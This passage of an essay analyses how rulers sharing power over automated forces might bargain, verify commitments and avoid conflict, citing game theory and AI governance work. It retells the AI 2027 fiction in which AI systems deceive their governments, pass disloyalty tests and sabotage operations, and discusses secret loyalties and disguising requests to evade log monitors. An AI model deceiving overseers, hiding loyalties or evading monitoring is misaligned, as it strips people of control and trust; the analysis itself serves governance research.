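In Moscow, eleven officers were enough to arrest Beria, and the Soviet public learned of it two weeks later. But the plotters still needed their party's approval. Within days they convened its Central Committee, and the minutes in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Beria is Condemned* show Khrushchev chairing an evening session on 3 July while one official after another spoke against Beria. The officers could also have refused or warned Beria. With an automated guard, Khrushchev would have had nobody to recruit, which might have saved Beria or let him arrest the others first.

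Of the three armed groups, Sudan's is the closest match. Each general had a separate force that answered to him, and neither depended much on public consent. One contributor to a Carnegie Endowment collection of expert comments (2023) describes a military-dominated commercial system that controls the country's surplus. The RSF also had income from gold. Rulers who live on gold and military companies need taxpayers much less than most governments do. But the generals still needed tens of thousands of fighters, whom they had to pay and who could desert. The group that depended least on the population also had by far the most destructive breakdown. With so few cases, this could easily be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if followers restrain rulers.

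OpenAI's founders, at the other extreme, could not compel anyone and relied on a few dozen researchers whom Google and others were trying to hire. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, and he returned five days later after employees protested, as Bloomberg Government recounts. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the company still could not function without its staff, who could leave. If AI systems had been doing the staff's work, the dismissal would probably have stood.

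## Whether AI could enforce promises and reveal secrets

Members of all four groups had to guess what a partner would do once he was stronger, and nobody could prove his intentions or commit himself to keeping a promise. Advanced AI might change this, because an AI system is software that others can copy, test and perhaps understand, which they can't do with a general's mind. If co-rulers acted through such systems, each ruler might be able to prove how strong his system was and what its instructions were, and the system might carry out a promise that he had come to regret.

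Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni discussed this possibility for AGIs in their 2022 analysis for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Each AGI could let the other inspect a copy of itself until the other understood its commitments. Or the two could together build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, and let it replace them both.

### Promises that depend on the other side's promise

One ruler's promise not to attack does not prevent a fight when surprise gives the attacker a large enough advantage. Suppose two rulers are evenly matched, a fight destroys a tenth of the prize, and surprise raises the attacker's chance of winning to 70 per cent. If both hold back, each can expect 0.50 of the prize. If only one attacks, he can expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and the other 0.27. If both attack, each can expect 0.45. Each ruler does better by attacking whatever the other does, yet both do better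 if neither attacks, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If A binds himself to hold back, B will still attack. As *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out, no one-sided commitment leads to cooperation in a game like this.

A conditional commitment takes effect only if the other side has made a matching one. Such promises easily become circular. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Two prisoners who each promise to do whatever the other does have the opposite problem, because they would keep their promises whether they both cooperated or both defected.

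Kalai and colleagues avoid the circle by making each commitment depend on the text of the other commitment rather than on the resulting action. They give the example of a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The lawyers know each other's types. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do it, both lawyers cooperate.

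Co-rulers could do the same with their AI systems. Each would install a system that attacks unless the partner's system follows the same rule. If both did, each ruler would get 0.50. A ruler who installed anything else would be attacked and get at most 0.45.

The general theorem applies to any two-player game. With a rich enough set of conditional commitments, the players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least the payoff he could secure against an opponent trying to minimize it. This holds even if they play only once and have no reputation to protect, and either may decline to commit.

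The theorem also covers lotteries, which matter when the rulers cannot divide a stake. In one of the games in *A commitment folk theorem*, two players get 2 each if both fight, but if only one fights, he gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Tossing a coin to decide who gives way would give each an average of 5. To make the toss fair, each player's device can contain a randomly chosen 0 or 1, with one player winning if the digits match and the other if they differ. Either player can make the odds even by choosing at random, whatever the other does. Powell objected to settling a war by lottery because the loser could refuse the result, but here the devices carry it out without giving him that chance.

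This shows that a good outcome is possible, but the rulers might not reach it. Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a ruler who is sure that his partner will attack gains nothing from a conditional system. Kalai and colleagues also describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life.

Computer programs that read each other's code come closest to such devices. The simplest kind cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so a trivial difference in the code is enough to start a fight. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a more robust kind, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate and defects if it finds none. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two such programs cooperate if their searches are long enough, even though each cooperates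 only if it can prove that the other will.

Duclaux and colleagues also modelled programs that get only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable. It also led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population and replaced less successful ones. Co-rulers might therefore gain something from incomplete inspections, if this result about very small programs carries over to AI systems.

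### Revealing only what a deal needs

Conditional promises are not enough when one ruler has secrets. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extended the theory to players with private information and found that a deal must still give no player a reason to lie about what he knows. Fey and Ramsay's imaginary clerk failed because, to meet that requirement, he had to give a weak ruler as much as a strong one.

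If a ruler's AI system can prove what he knows, the requirement disappears. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning is either 0.4 or 0.7, and a fight destroys a tenth of the prize. The rulers could agree that A's system will reveal the truth, and that A will get 0.41 of the prize if he is weak and 0.68 if he is strong. Each share equals what A would expect from fighting plus half of what peace saves. If the two cases are equally likely, B expects 0.455 from this agreement and 0.405 from a fight. A would do worse by refusing, because B's system would then attack him.

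Sometimes rulers would reveal everything without any such agreement, through a process economists call unravelling. The strongest have good reason to prove their strength. Once they do, the next strongest are the strongest of those still silent, so they have the same reason to reveal theirs. This continues down the ranks until others take silence as an admission of weakness.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which disclosure fails to prevent a war. One country does not know whether its neighbour's army is strong. The neighbour also has a weak point in one of two places, but the country does not risk a sneak attack because it would lose more by choosing the wrong place than it would gain by choosing the right one. Inspectors sent to measure the army would also find the weak point, so a strong neighbour keeps them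 out. The country then offers it terms suited to a weak neighbour, and it goes to war instead of accepting them.

Their solution is to make disclosure conditional as well. Each player's device reveals his secrets only to players whose devices are committed to the agreed deal, and helps punish any player whose device is not. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that players with such devices can reach any feasible outcome that each prefers to being punished by the rest, including any that wastes nothing. The neighbour in the example could prove its strength to a country that had already bound itself not to exploit the weak point.

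The proof covers any number of players, but it offers three co-rulers limited reassurance. It considers one ruler breaking the agreement alone, not two breaking it together. Also, if A and B together could reduce C to almost nothing, the theorem allows a deal that gives C almost nothing.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that can do this even when the other programs are not exact copies of it. It simulates what the other programs would do, but occasionally cooperates without checking, so that the simulations do not go on for ever. A cheat can exploit those occasions, but if the program skips the check 1 per cent of the time, cheating gains at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

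To keep the secrets safe, the rulers' AI systems could put copies of themselves in a sealed computing environment. The copies would read each other's full code and send out only the resulting decisions. If any copy tried to pass on something another had refused to disclose, the environment would delete its own contents.

Even a truthful disclosure can be used to manipulate someone. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a small game in which a cautious player avoids one branch because of what might happen there, leaving his opponent with a payoff of 2. When the opponent truthfully commits to one of his own later moves, the cautious player chooses differently and the opponent gets 3. Co-rulers would therefore have to agree beforehand on what each must reveal, because a ruler who chooses his own disclosures will choose the ones that benefit him.

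### Conflicts that would remain

The 2022 analysis also covers which kinds of conflict would remain. It lists the ways parties that maximise their expected gains can end up in a fight that leaves them all worse off. Three of these are Fearon's causes, which better disclosure and commitment would address.

The main addition to Fearon's list is miscoordination, in which peaceful outcomes are available but the parties fail to settle on the same one. Fearon had assumed that they would find one. In two less likely cases, the parties might settle into a wasteful pattern that neither can leave on its own, or one might refuse to cooperate because it fears that the other punishes cooperation.

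A party might also be willing to fight out of pure spite, or because it refuses ever to stop punishing an opponent who rejects its preferred settlement. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers both motives and thinks their extreme forms are unlikely in AGIs. Milder forms still narrow the range of acceptable deals, because a ruler who enjoys his rival's losses has less reason to avoid fighting. Human rulers who have fought each other for years could easily have such feelings, and inspecting their machines would not remove those feelings.

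### An enforcer built by both sides

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, shows what a jointly built successor might look like. It is fiction written as a forecast, so it gives no evidence that such a system would work. In both of its endings, an American and a Chinese superintelligence design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty between them. Under international monitoring and at about the same pace, the two countries then replace their existing AI systems with Consensus-1 and their chips with hardware that can run nothing else.

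The gradual replacement is meant to make cheating riskier as it proceeds. If each side has a force of 100 and has converted 30 per cent of it to enforce the treaty, a side that broke the treaty would have only 70 left to fight with. It would face the other side's 100 plus the 30 it had converted itself. Neither side has to find every hidden data centre beforehand, because the converted systems would help look for them.

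Those numbers hold only if the enforcer is what both sides think it is. If A had secretly built it to obey him, the same conversion would give him 130 against B's 70.

Something like this happens in the story. In the ending where the United States races ahead, both superintelligences deceive their governments. Consensus-1 enforces a compromise between them and later kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the American system reports the negotiations honestly to the White House, but the Chinese system betrays its own government and tells it about a decoy treaty instead of the real one. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress mass protests, and a drone-assisted coup follows. The two AI systems don't go to war in either ending, but the treaty fails to protect the people who relied on it.

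### Whether the inspected copy is the real system

Even after studying his partner's program, a ruler still has to know that the partner's army runs it. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this obstacle to their own proposal. A could show B a peaceful system while keeping a different one hidden, or replace the peaceful one after the inspectors leave.

Reading the program may also be harder than the theory assumes. A neural network's commitments, if it has any, are encoded somewhere in a vast collection of numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had worked together. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* also warns that having to reveal strategies or code may be impractical. Some limits may be impossible to overcome through engineering if the only way to learn how a very complex system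 would act is to run computationally demanding simulations of it.

AI systems much more capable than people might find methods of proof that nobody has thought of, but they might equally find new methods of forgery, and there is no good reason yet to expect one to outpace the other. If the rulers built a successor AI together, they would avoid part of the problem, because neither would have to make sense of a finished machine that the other had designed. They would still have to check that they had both installed the same system.

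It also matters whose machines do the checking. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats offer Chinese officials tests meant to show that China's AI system is disloyal. The officials have older models run the tests in China's own data centres, and the disloyal system passes. By then, that system may have been in charge of the data centres' security.

### Commitments made in haste

Even rulers who can commit perfectly may commit to incompatible demands. Two evenly matched rulers who would lose a tenth of the prize by fighting can accept any split that gives each between 0.45 and 0.55 of it. Each can irrevocably set his AI system to demand 0.54, or leave it flexible. If both leave their systems flexible, they split the prize equally. If only one commits, he gets 0.54 and the other accepts 0.46. If both commit, they fight, and each can expect 0.45.

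If *q* is the chance that the partner's system is firm, a firm system is worth 0.54 − 0.09*q* and a flexible one 0.50 − 0.04*q*. A firm system is better unless *q* is above 0.8. If neither partner can see the other's choice and both reason the same way, each chooses a firm system 80 per cent of the time. They then fight 64 per cent of the time, even though they have no secrets about their strength and their promises are perfectly binding.

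If the rulers can see each other's choices, each has a reason to hurry. The first to visibly set his system to demand 0.54 gets it, because the other then does best to give in. Writers on AI conflict call this a commitment race. A ruler who pauses to think may find that his partner has already committed himself, perhaps before understanding what he was demanding.

A more destructive fight makes rulers more cautious here. If fighting would destroy half the prize, demanding 0.54 is worth the risk only when *q* is below 0.16.

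The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses one remedy, a fallback clause that makes the systems try a second bargaining procedure before they fight if their commitments clash. Two firm systems with such a clause could toss a coin for the 0.54, and each would expect 0.50. But both rulers must have included the clause before the clash. A ruler who relied on it might also take a harder line, which would be disastrous if the other ruler's system had no such clause.

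Another remedy, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to accept unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose B thinks 0.50 is fair and A demands 0.54. If B agrees 55 per cent of the time and fights otherwise, A expects slightly less than 0.50, so it gains nothing by demanding more. They may still fight if they honestly disagree about what is fair, but less often than if B always refused.

### Threats that machines would carry out

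Technology that makes promises binding can also make threats binding. A might set his system to wreck the country's power stations unless B hands over 70 per cent of the prize. B could normally dismiss this threat, because A would be ruining himself too. But if the system will certainly carry it out and A can no longer stop it, B may prefer to give in. If B has already bound his own system never to give in, both rulers lose the power stations.

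According to the 2022 analysis, perfect commitment and disclosure might eliminate the problems of broken promises and hidden information, but small improvements along the way could make matters worse by encouraging parties to threaten more often. The analysis cites the center's unpublished modelling as support. Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency steadily helped, but their players could only cooperate or defect, and had none of the many means of extortion that co-rulers have.

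A ruler might defend against threats by giving his AI system a surrogate goal. The system would treat threats to do something harmless, such as running a simulation of clouds, exactly as it treats threats against what he values. A rival could then gain as much by threatening the harmless thing, and nobody would get hurt if he carried out the threat. But the rival has to believe that the substitute works, which brings back the problem of inspecting the system.

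### Weapons before trust

AI systems may also be able to break into a rival's command network years before anyone can build an AI whose promises others can check. Early systems would then be much better than people at starting conflicts but little better at avoiding them. Even when rulers know how to build more transparent systems, a ruler who puts time and talent into building them may fall behind rivals who don't.

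DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the abilities their theorem requires. The proofs about cooperating programs apply to a few lines of code written for those proofs, and they don't show how to prove similar things about a large neural network.

The best answer to this objection is probably to start early, while neither ruler knows who will pull ahead and both would gain from a device that protects the loser. After the breakthrough, the winner has much less reason to help build it. But both rulers must also trust the device. In *AI 2027*, engineers on both sides think they can verify a slowdown, but neither government is convinced, and the two countries keep racing.

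### Binding the machine and binding its owner

The theory assumes that the party making a promise is also the one that carries it out. This fits an AGI that bargains for itself, but it fits a co-ruler much less well, because he relies on a separate AI system to carry out his promises. He can order the system to respect a treaty, then a month later shut it down, retrain it or restore an older version. His partner can inspect the system, but will learn only what it will do if the co-ruler leaves it alone.

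Inspection also reveals more about strength than about intentions. A's system could show B how many drones A has and perhaps what orders he has given, but not what A will want next year. This limit matters less than it seems because, in Fey and Ramsay's analysis, secrets about strength are more dangerous than secrets about intentions.

An enforcer can bind a ruler only if it outranks him. Consensus-1 does, because its treaty takes precedence over any later order or attempt to retrain it. Co-rulers who accepted such a system would give up the final say over their own forces, which is what made them rulers. They would be safer from each other, but they would depend on the enforcer having no hidden flaw, because they could not correct one later. Some might well prefer to live with the risk of a coup.

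The enforcer has to be extremely reliable if the rulers care about the distant future. Take two evenly matched rulers who split the prize equally under its protection, with a fight destroying a tenth of the prize. Each year there is a small chance that A will escape the enforcer's control and seize everything. If B values next year at 0.9 of this year, he prefers this arrangement to fighting now only if that chance is below about 1.2 per cent a year. If he values next year at 0.99 of this year, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. (A larger share for B would raise both figures.)

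### What inspectors could check in 2025 and 2026

A model's identity is easier to establish, at least in part, than anything else co-rulers would want to know. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file, changes if anyone alters a single number in the model. B can use it to confirm that the model in A's archive is the one he inspected last month, but it does not show which model A's drones are running. A chip could sign a statement about the software it has loaded, but the chip is in A's building, where A can try to tamper with it.

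Training is harder to verify. A developer could keep records and intermediate versions of a model, and inspectors could repeat parts of the training to check that they get the same result. A match would confirm how the developer trained that model, but it wouldn't rule out other models or show what this one had learned. *AI 2027* explains that a company can write down the principles it wants a model to follow and train the model on them, but cannot check whether the training worked.

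Inspectors can reliably tell whether chips are switched off. An appendix to *AI 2027* describes this as the surest way to verify a treaty between the United States and China, but an extremely costly one. Spies and satellites are cheaper but easier to fool. Monitoring devices attached to the chips could report what the chips are doing, if both sides helped design the devices and regularly checked them for tampering. The scenario attributes confidence in this method to the AI systems of 2027, not to the engineers of 2025. The appendix adds that current lie detectors, which might otherwise be used on the rulers themselves, do not work very well.

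In the summer of 2026, tools for enforcing promises and revealing secrets were still mostly proposals. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, treats whether countries could verify each other's compliance as a key question. The think tank IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor the use of AI chips without other countries' help. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the lead writer of *AI 2027* now wants the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown.

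*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments could slow AI down without waiting for futuristic technology, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Co-rulers could copy this more easily than rival states, since their data centres are in the same country and each could post his own people in the other's. But they would then depend on human beings again, and auditors can take bribes or be arrested by the ruler they are auditing.

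Most of these methods are meant to detect large training projects, which need huge numbers of chips. *AI 2027* estimates that a hidden cluster with 5 per cent of a country's computing power could do research only about 5 per cent as fast, so a little cheating would not matter much at first. But a co-ruler may have to fear threats that need almost no computing power, such as a stolen password or a secret instruction in his guards' software.

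## Bargains that could keep co-rulers from fighting

Until somebody builds an enforcer that every co-ruler trusts, the co-rulers will need bargains that depend less on technology nobody has. Dividing the revenue fairly would not be enough. Meng and colleagues give the example of oil-rich Arab monarchies, where citizens get well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics. Those citizens get a share of the revenue but have no power, because they cannot make the ruler keep paying.

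A ruler may also agree to share power and then undermine the deal before it takes hold, a case Powell later modelled. Suppose A and B are equally strong and a fight destroys a tenth of the prize, as in most of the examples below. B can expect 0.45 of the prize from fighting now. He would get 0.50 under a deal that held, but only 0.27 if A undermined it and cut B's chance of winning a fight to 30 per cent. B should sign only if he thinks the deal is more than 78 per cent likely to hold.

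### Fixed shares and joint control of growth

Co-rulers could fix each one's share of the country's computing power and let the total grow only when all of them agree. This addresses the cause of the commitment problem, which is that relative power can shift. Two rulers with half each could both multiply their computing power by ten without changing either one's chance of winning a fight.

The shares could become somewhat unequal. Powell's rule for patient rulers implies that A's chance of winning can rise to about 61 per cent before B has reason to attack. A would need 57 per cent more computing power than B to reach that threshold if the chances of winning are proportional to computing power, but only 25 per cent more if they are proportional to its square. Inspectors would therefore have to find any large hidden data centre but could miss a few small ones.

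Special chips might help enforce the shares. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how people use the chip. The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes chips that only report their activity, leaving people to punish violations, from chips that block forbidden work. A chip could also stop working unless somebody regularly renewed its licence.

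The licence is meant for chips that fall into the wrong hands, but co-rulers could adapt it by requiring every ruler's signature on each renewal. The English Parliament did something similar with money after 1688. Meng and colleagues recount that it controlled military funding and passed one-year budgets that did not roll over, so the Crown had to keep returning for money. A co-ruler who seized all the machines could use them only until the licences ran out. He would presumably attack the day after a renewal, so the licences would have to be short. But short licences are dangerous too, because any ruler could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

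In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a plan for states that relies on similar controls. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list rather than another prediction.

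The forum essay *AI 2040*, named after the plan it criticizes, argues that the plan contains only half a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would see all computing power and be able to destroy each other's but has no real procedures for making decisions. That gap would be worse for co-rulers, who would share one government and have to decide every year what to build.

The other problem is that a cap lets unused potential build up, which Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares to dry tinder. If the deal broke down, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. A month's head start gives a bigger advantage when progress is faster, so for co-rulers, a cap would prevent a power shift now at the risk of a larger one later.

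As a remedy, the plan would let each side destroy the other's computing power if it is willing to lose its own. Co-rulers who did this would deliberately raise *d* so high that no shift in power could make a preventive attack worthwhile. But a ruler who secretly disabled his partner's means of destruction would no longer be deterred. A ruler is also unlikely to destroy the data centres because his partner has taken 2 per cent more than his share, so a patient cheat could take another 2 per cent every year.

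Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to use a more limited penalty, sabotaging any project that aims at sole dominance. Co-rulers could agree beforehand that anyone who exceeds his share loses one data centre. They would need some way to distinguish this penalty from the start of an attack.

None of these controls would prevent a secret lead in software. If A finds a method that gets twice as much work out of each chip, and both rulers have the same number of chips, his chance of winning is 67 per cent, or 80 per cent if chances are proportional to the square of the work done. An inspector who counts chips would not detect this advantage. The rulers could agree to share every discovery, but each would have the most reason to hide his most important ones.

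### Every ruler's signature on the AI's instructions

In *AI 2027*, a committee takes charge of the leading American AI project in late 2027. Its members are five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. A few of them fantasise about taking over the world.

The project's AI systems follow a written description of how they should behave, called the Spec. The full committee must approve any change to it. The committee's formally approved orders outrank those of individual project leaders, whose orders outrank everyone else's. Under the Spec, the systems also must not help with any unapproved attempt to change the goals of future AI.

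These rules address the sudden power shift that would follow if one member retrained the system to obey him. He would need every other member's signature, and the AI systems should refuse to help if he tried to retrain it without them. The members also don't have to decide who has the final say over the system, since no member has it alone.

A member blocked by a veto might still remove the person who holds it. If a majority can approve orders, it could order the systems to arrest a colleague without changing the Spec. Chile's commanders got around Leigh's veto in a similar way, by removing him. To prevent this, co-rulers would need to require unanimity to remove a member or use force against one, as well as to change the Spec.

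Unanimity is hard to reach in a large group. If each member independently had a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a useful change, three members would all agree 86 per cent of the time, ten members 60 per cent and twenty members 36 per cent. Any member could also demand a favour in return for signing. If somebody found a dangerous flaw in the air defences, the rulers might not have time to collect signatures, but an exception for emergencies would encourage people to fake them.

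Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of automated weapons, with more approvals for larger changes in strategy. Co-rulers could require one signature for a patrol, two for moving forces near another ruler's headquarters, and every ruler's signature for retraining the weapons.

If one member gained a secret lead, the committee might keep signing changes, but the signatures might offer little protection. Forethought argues that when one AI project is far ahead, nobody else can reliably check its systems for secret loyalties. The leader knows much more about hiding such loyalties than the others know about finding them, and the AI systems doing the checking may also be disloyal. B could then sign a change that looked like routine maintenance but made the system obey A. A could also train another system in secret.

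The committee in *AI 2027* adopts its rules when nobody is confident of winning power. Would-be plotters hold back because they fear that their allies or the AI will betray them. The project has also just switched to systems whose reasoning people can read, which makes secret loyalties harder to plant. The timing is plausible, since people are more willing to accept limits on everyone when they don't know who would otherwise win.

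### Logs that every ruler can read

As a second safeguard, every member of the committee can read the logs of all use of the AI models, and so can the members' staff and AI assistants. This rule is meant to stop anyone from getting superhuman help with a plot against the others. It also reduces the members' uncertainty about each other's intentions and makes a surprise attack harder to prepare.

The scenario tests this rule in a presidential election the following spring. Committee members support different candidates, but the logs prevent any of them from secretly getting campaign advice from the strongest model. After some argument, they give both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might otherwise go public.

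The logs can deter a surprise attack even if they don't reveal every plot. Suppose winning a fight is worth 0.90 to a ruler, losing is worth nothing, and peace is worth 0.50. If he plots in secret, his attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but if his partner finds out and strikes first, he wins only 10 per cent of the time. Plotting is then worth 0.81 on average if it stays secret and 0.09 if it is discovered, so he does better by keeping the peace if the chance of discovery is more than 43 per cent.

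Suppose that preparing the attack takes ten requests to an AI system. If his partner's readers recognise one suspicious request in five, they will catch him 89 per cent of the time. If he has a secret lead and his AI can disguise the requests so well that the readers recognise only one in fifty, they will catch him 18 per cent of the time. Logs that deterred him last year would then no longer deter him.

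Keeping the logs would not be difficult. Choussat and Khoja note that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save the records of their experiments, so inspectors might need little more than permission to read them. Letting the rulers read each other's logs would be a bigger problem for them. If a ruler asked his AI where his defences were weak, his rivals would see the answer too, and he couldn't get private advice about how much to concede in a negotiation.

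Logs could even start a fight, because a study of how to protect a palace looks much like a study of how to storm one. A nervous ruler who misreads such an entry may attack first. The rulers would need to agree on what happens after an alarming entry. For example, its author might have to explain it within a day, while everyone's forces stay in place.

Co-rulers would also have to be careful about exemptions. In *AI 2027* the committee cannot read consumer data, which seems harmless in the story because consumers don't have access to the most powerful models. Co-rulers who copied this exemption would have to make sure none of them could pose as a consumer. A plot against a colleague could also easily begin in a face-to-face conversation, which would not be recorded in the logs.

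### Separate domains

Each ruler could have his own territory, force and AI systems instead of sharing one system with the others. This removes the quarrel over who has the final say, and each ruler can defend what he has without relying on a vote.

But forces kept for defence can usually attack as well. Meng and colleagues describe how Iraqi governments gave the Kurds autonomy in the north, where the Kurdish militia meant Baghdad would suffer losses if it broke the agreement. When Baghdad was weak after the wars of 1991 and 2003, the Kurds' existing government and army helped them become independent in practice, though not formally. A co-ruler with a separate domain would have the same opportunity whenever his partners were in trouble.

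If the rulers divide the forces by type, with A getting the air force and B the police, one invention could make either force much more valuable and shift the balance of power without anybody breaking the deal. It would be safer to give each ruler a share of every force, though this would require a lot of duplication and might weaken the country's defense. One ruler could divide the forces into two packages and let the other choose, which would give the first a reason to divide them fairly, at least at the start.

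Separate domains would probably hold up better than shared control if one ruler gained a secret lead. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty or weakness does not affect all of it, and notes that projects with similar abilities can monitor each other's systems. Suppose A has a 30 per cent chance of breaking into any one design. If B and C use the same design, he has a 30 per cent chance of getting into both forces, but only 9 per cent if their designs are unrelated. His chance of getting into at least one force rises to 51 per cent, but if he gets into only one, the other ruler can still fight back.

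This protection works only if the remaining forces intervene. Forethought observes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. That would be easier if each ruler were concerned only with his own domain, so the bargain would have to include a promise to defend each other.

### Taking turns, drawing lots and paying rivals

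If an office cannot be divided, co-rulers might settle who holds it by taking turns. For much of the twentieth century, each Mexican president served a single six-year term and then picked his successor. Meng and colleagues credit this unwritten rule with ending violent conflicts over the succession. Choosing a successor in advance has a known weakness, called the crown prince effect. Once everyone expects a particular person to rule next, he is better placed to seize power early, and he may do so if he fears that the ruler will choose someone else.

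Co-rulers who took turns would also face the opposite temptation, since whoever held the office might refuse to leave. Suppose the office-holder gets 60 per cent of each year's prize and his partner gets 40, they swap every year, and they value next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's. Handing over the office is then worth about 4.95 to the ruler leaving it. Keeping it by force is worth more if his chance of winning is above 55 per cent. With six-year terms, he has to wait longer for his next turn, so this threshold falls to 52 per cent.

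Co-rulers can safely take turns holding an office if it brings money and honours, but can hardly do so if it brings command of the AI systems. Chile's military commanders dropped their plan to rotate the junta's leadership once Pinochet held executive power. A ruler may also use his term to gain access to his partners' systems and keep that access after leaving office on schedule, which would give him a dangerous secret lead.

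Lotteries have the same limitation unless the draw itself transfers control. A ruler with better software than the others should not supply the random numbers.

A ruler who accepts a side payment has to consider its future value. If AI makes everyone vastly richer, a fortune paid today may soon seem small. Patell and Guest suggest, for a related purpose, using things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Land, titles and precedence at ceremonies might also keep their value, and none of them would help the recipient win a fight.

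### Merging forces in stages

Merging the rulers' forces would spare them from having to guard against each other, and a merged force could not easily fight itself. But merging is hard, as Sudan's generals found, because whoever disarms first loses his bargaining power. Meng and colleagues note that many civil-war settlements try to solve this by letting rebels keep their weapons as part of a new national army.

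That solution depends on people, because a former rebel battalion in a national army may still obey its old commander. A drone obeys whoever holds its credentials, so a co-ruler who hands his machines to a partner's army gives up all their strength at once.

Both rulers would do better to transfer equal numbers of units to a joint force that acts only when both agree. Suppose each has 50 units and transfers 5 at a time. If ruler A goes first, he briefly has 45 units to ruler B's 50. If chances of winning are proportional to strength, this lowers A's chance by less than three percentage points. B then transfers 5, and they are equal again.

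Cheating becomes more dangerous near the end of the merger. If A hides 5 extra units at the start, he has 55 against 50, and a 52 per cent chance of winning. When each ruler has only 5 units left under his own control, the same 5 hidden units give A 10 against 5, and a 67 per cent chance. The joint force could remove this advantage by defending whichever ruler is attacked, but it would then need to judge who attacked whom. If it stays neutral, the rulers should probably stop the merger well before the end and continue guarding against each other to some extent.

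### When one ruler is about to pull ahead

All these bargains are at risk when one side is about to become much stronger. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider how the United States, in that position, could reassure rivals that it would not trample them, their term for threatening a rival's survival. They see two problems with any such promise. A penalty for breaking it may become trivial once AI has made the stronger side far richer (the power-shift problem), and the intentions of the stronger side's leader may change (the type-shift problem).

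One measure, "tying hands", creates a penalty that a leader suffers only if he breaks his promise. In Patell and Guest's model, the penalty must be at least as large as everything an aggressive leader would gain by dominating his rival. Any leader, even an aggressive one, then keeps his word, so his rival doesn't need to find out which kind he is.

Most of their practical examples depend on a public or a legislature. A government could make a public pledge, appoint officials with a record of restraint, or give Congress more say before a first strike. Co-rulers have no voters or Congress to answer to. Even where a legislature exists, rules written for human armies may not cover an automated attack. A 2014 American bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An automated strike that ended in an afternoon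 might meet neither condition.

Courts have a similar limitation. Meng and colleagues note that dictators sometimes obey their own courts because respect for the law attracts investment and makes the regime look legitimate. Co-rulers with an automated economy would need less of both, so they would have less reason to obey. The courts that constrained one-party state governments in the American South belonged to a federal government with authority over the states, whereas no higher government would have authority over co-rulers.

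"Sunk costs" are losses a leader accepts now to prove his good intentions, and they need no audience. Patell and Guest show why they do not work here. Suppose a preventive war would mean a loss of 1 for either kind of leader, and an aggressive leader would gain 5 by dominating his rival later. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 1 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 6, because peace also gives him time to become dominant. Any loss large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore deter the restrained one too. Losses that continue in instalments, whatever the leader does, have the same flaw.

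A promise that would otherwise hold can fail because a restrained leader may later turn aggressive, which is the type-shift problem. In the model, the weaker side stays at peace only if the chance of this happening is no greater than the harm of a preventive war divided by the harm of being trampled. If being trampled is twenty times as bad as fighting now, the limit is 5 per cent. A half per cent chance each year would reach that limit in about ten years. Co-rulers who expect to govern together for decades would therefore have to worry about this risk even if they fully trusted each other today.

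A bargain is easier to reach if the rival expects to catch up a few years after the breakthrough, because the leader then has to show restraint only until that happens. A ruler who is about to pull ahead could therefore offer a temporary safeguard and a date for sharing the technology.

These measures would not work if one ruler kept a breakthrough secret, because the others wouldn't know to ask for reassurance. Offering reassurance unprompted might also reveal the breakthrough. Patell and Guest warn that others could take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons are coming. Co-rulers would therefore do better to agree to make these measures routine before anyone needs them.

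### Hostages, locked weapons and automatic penalties

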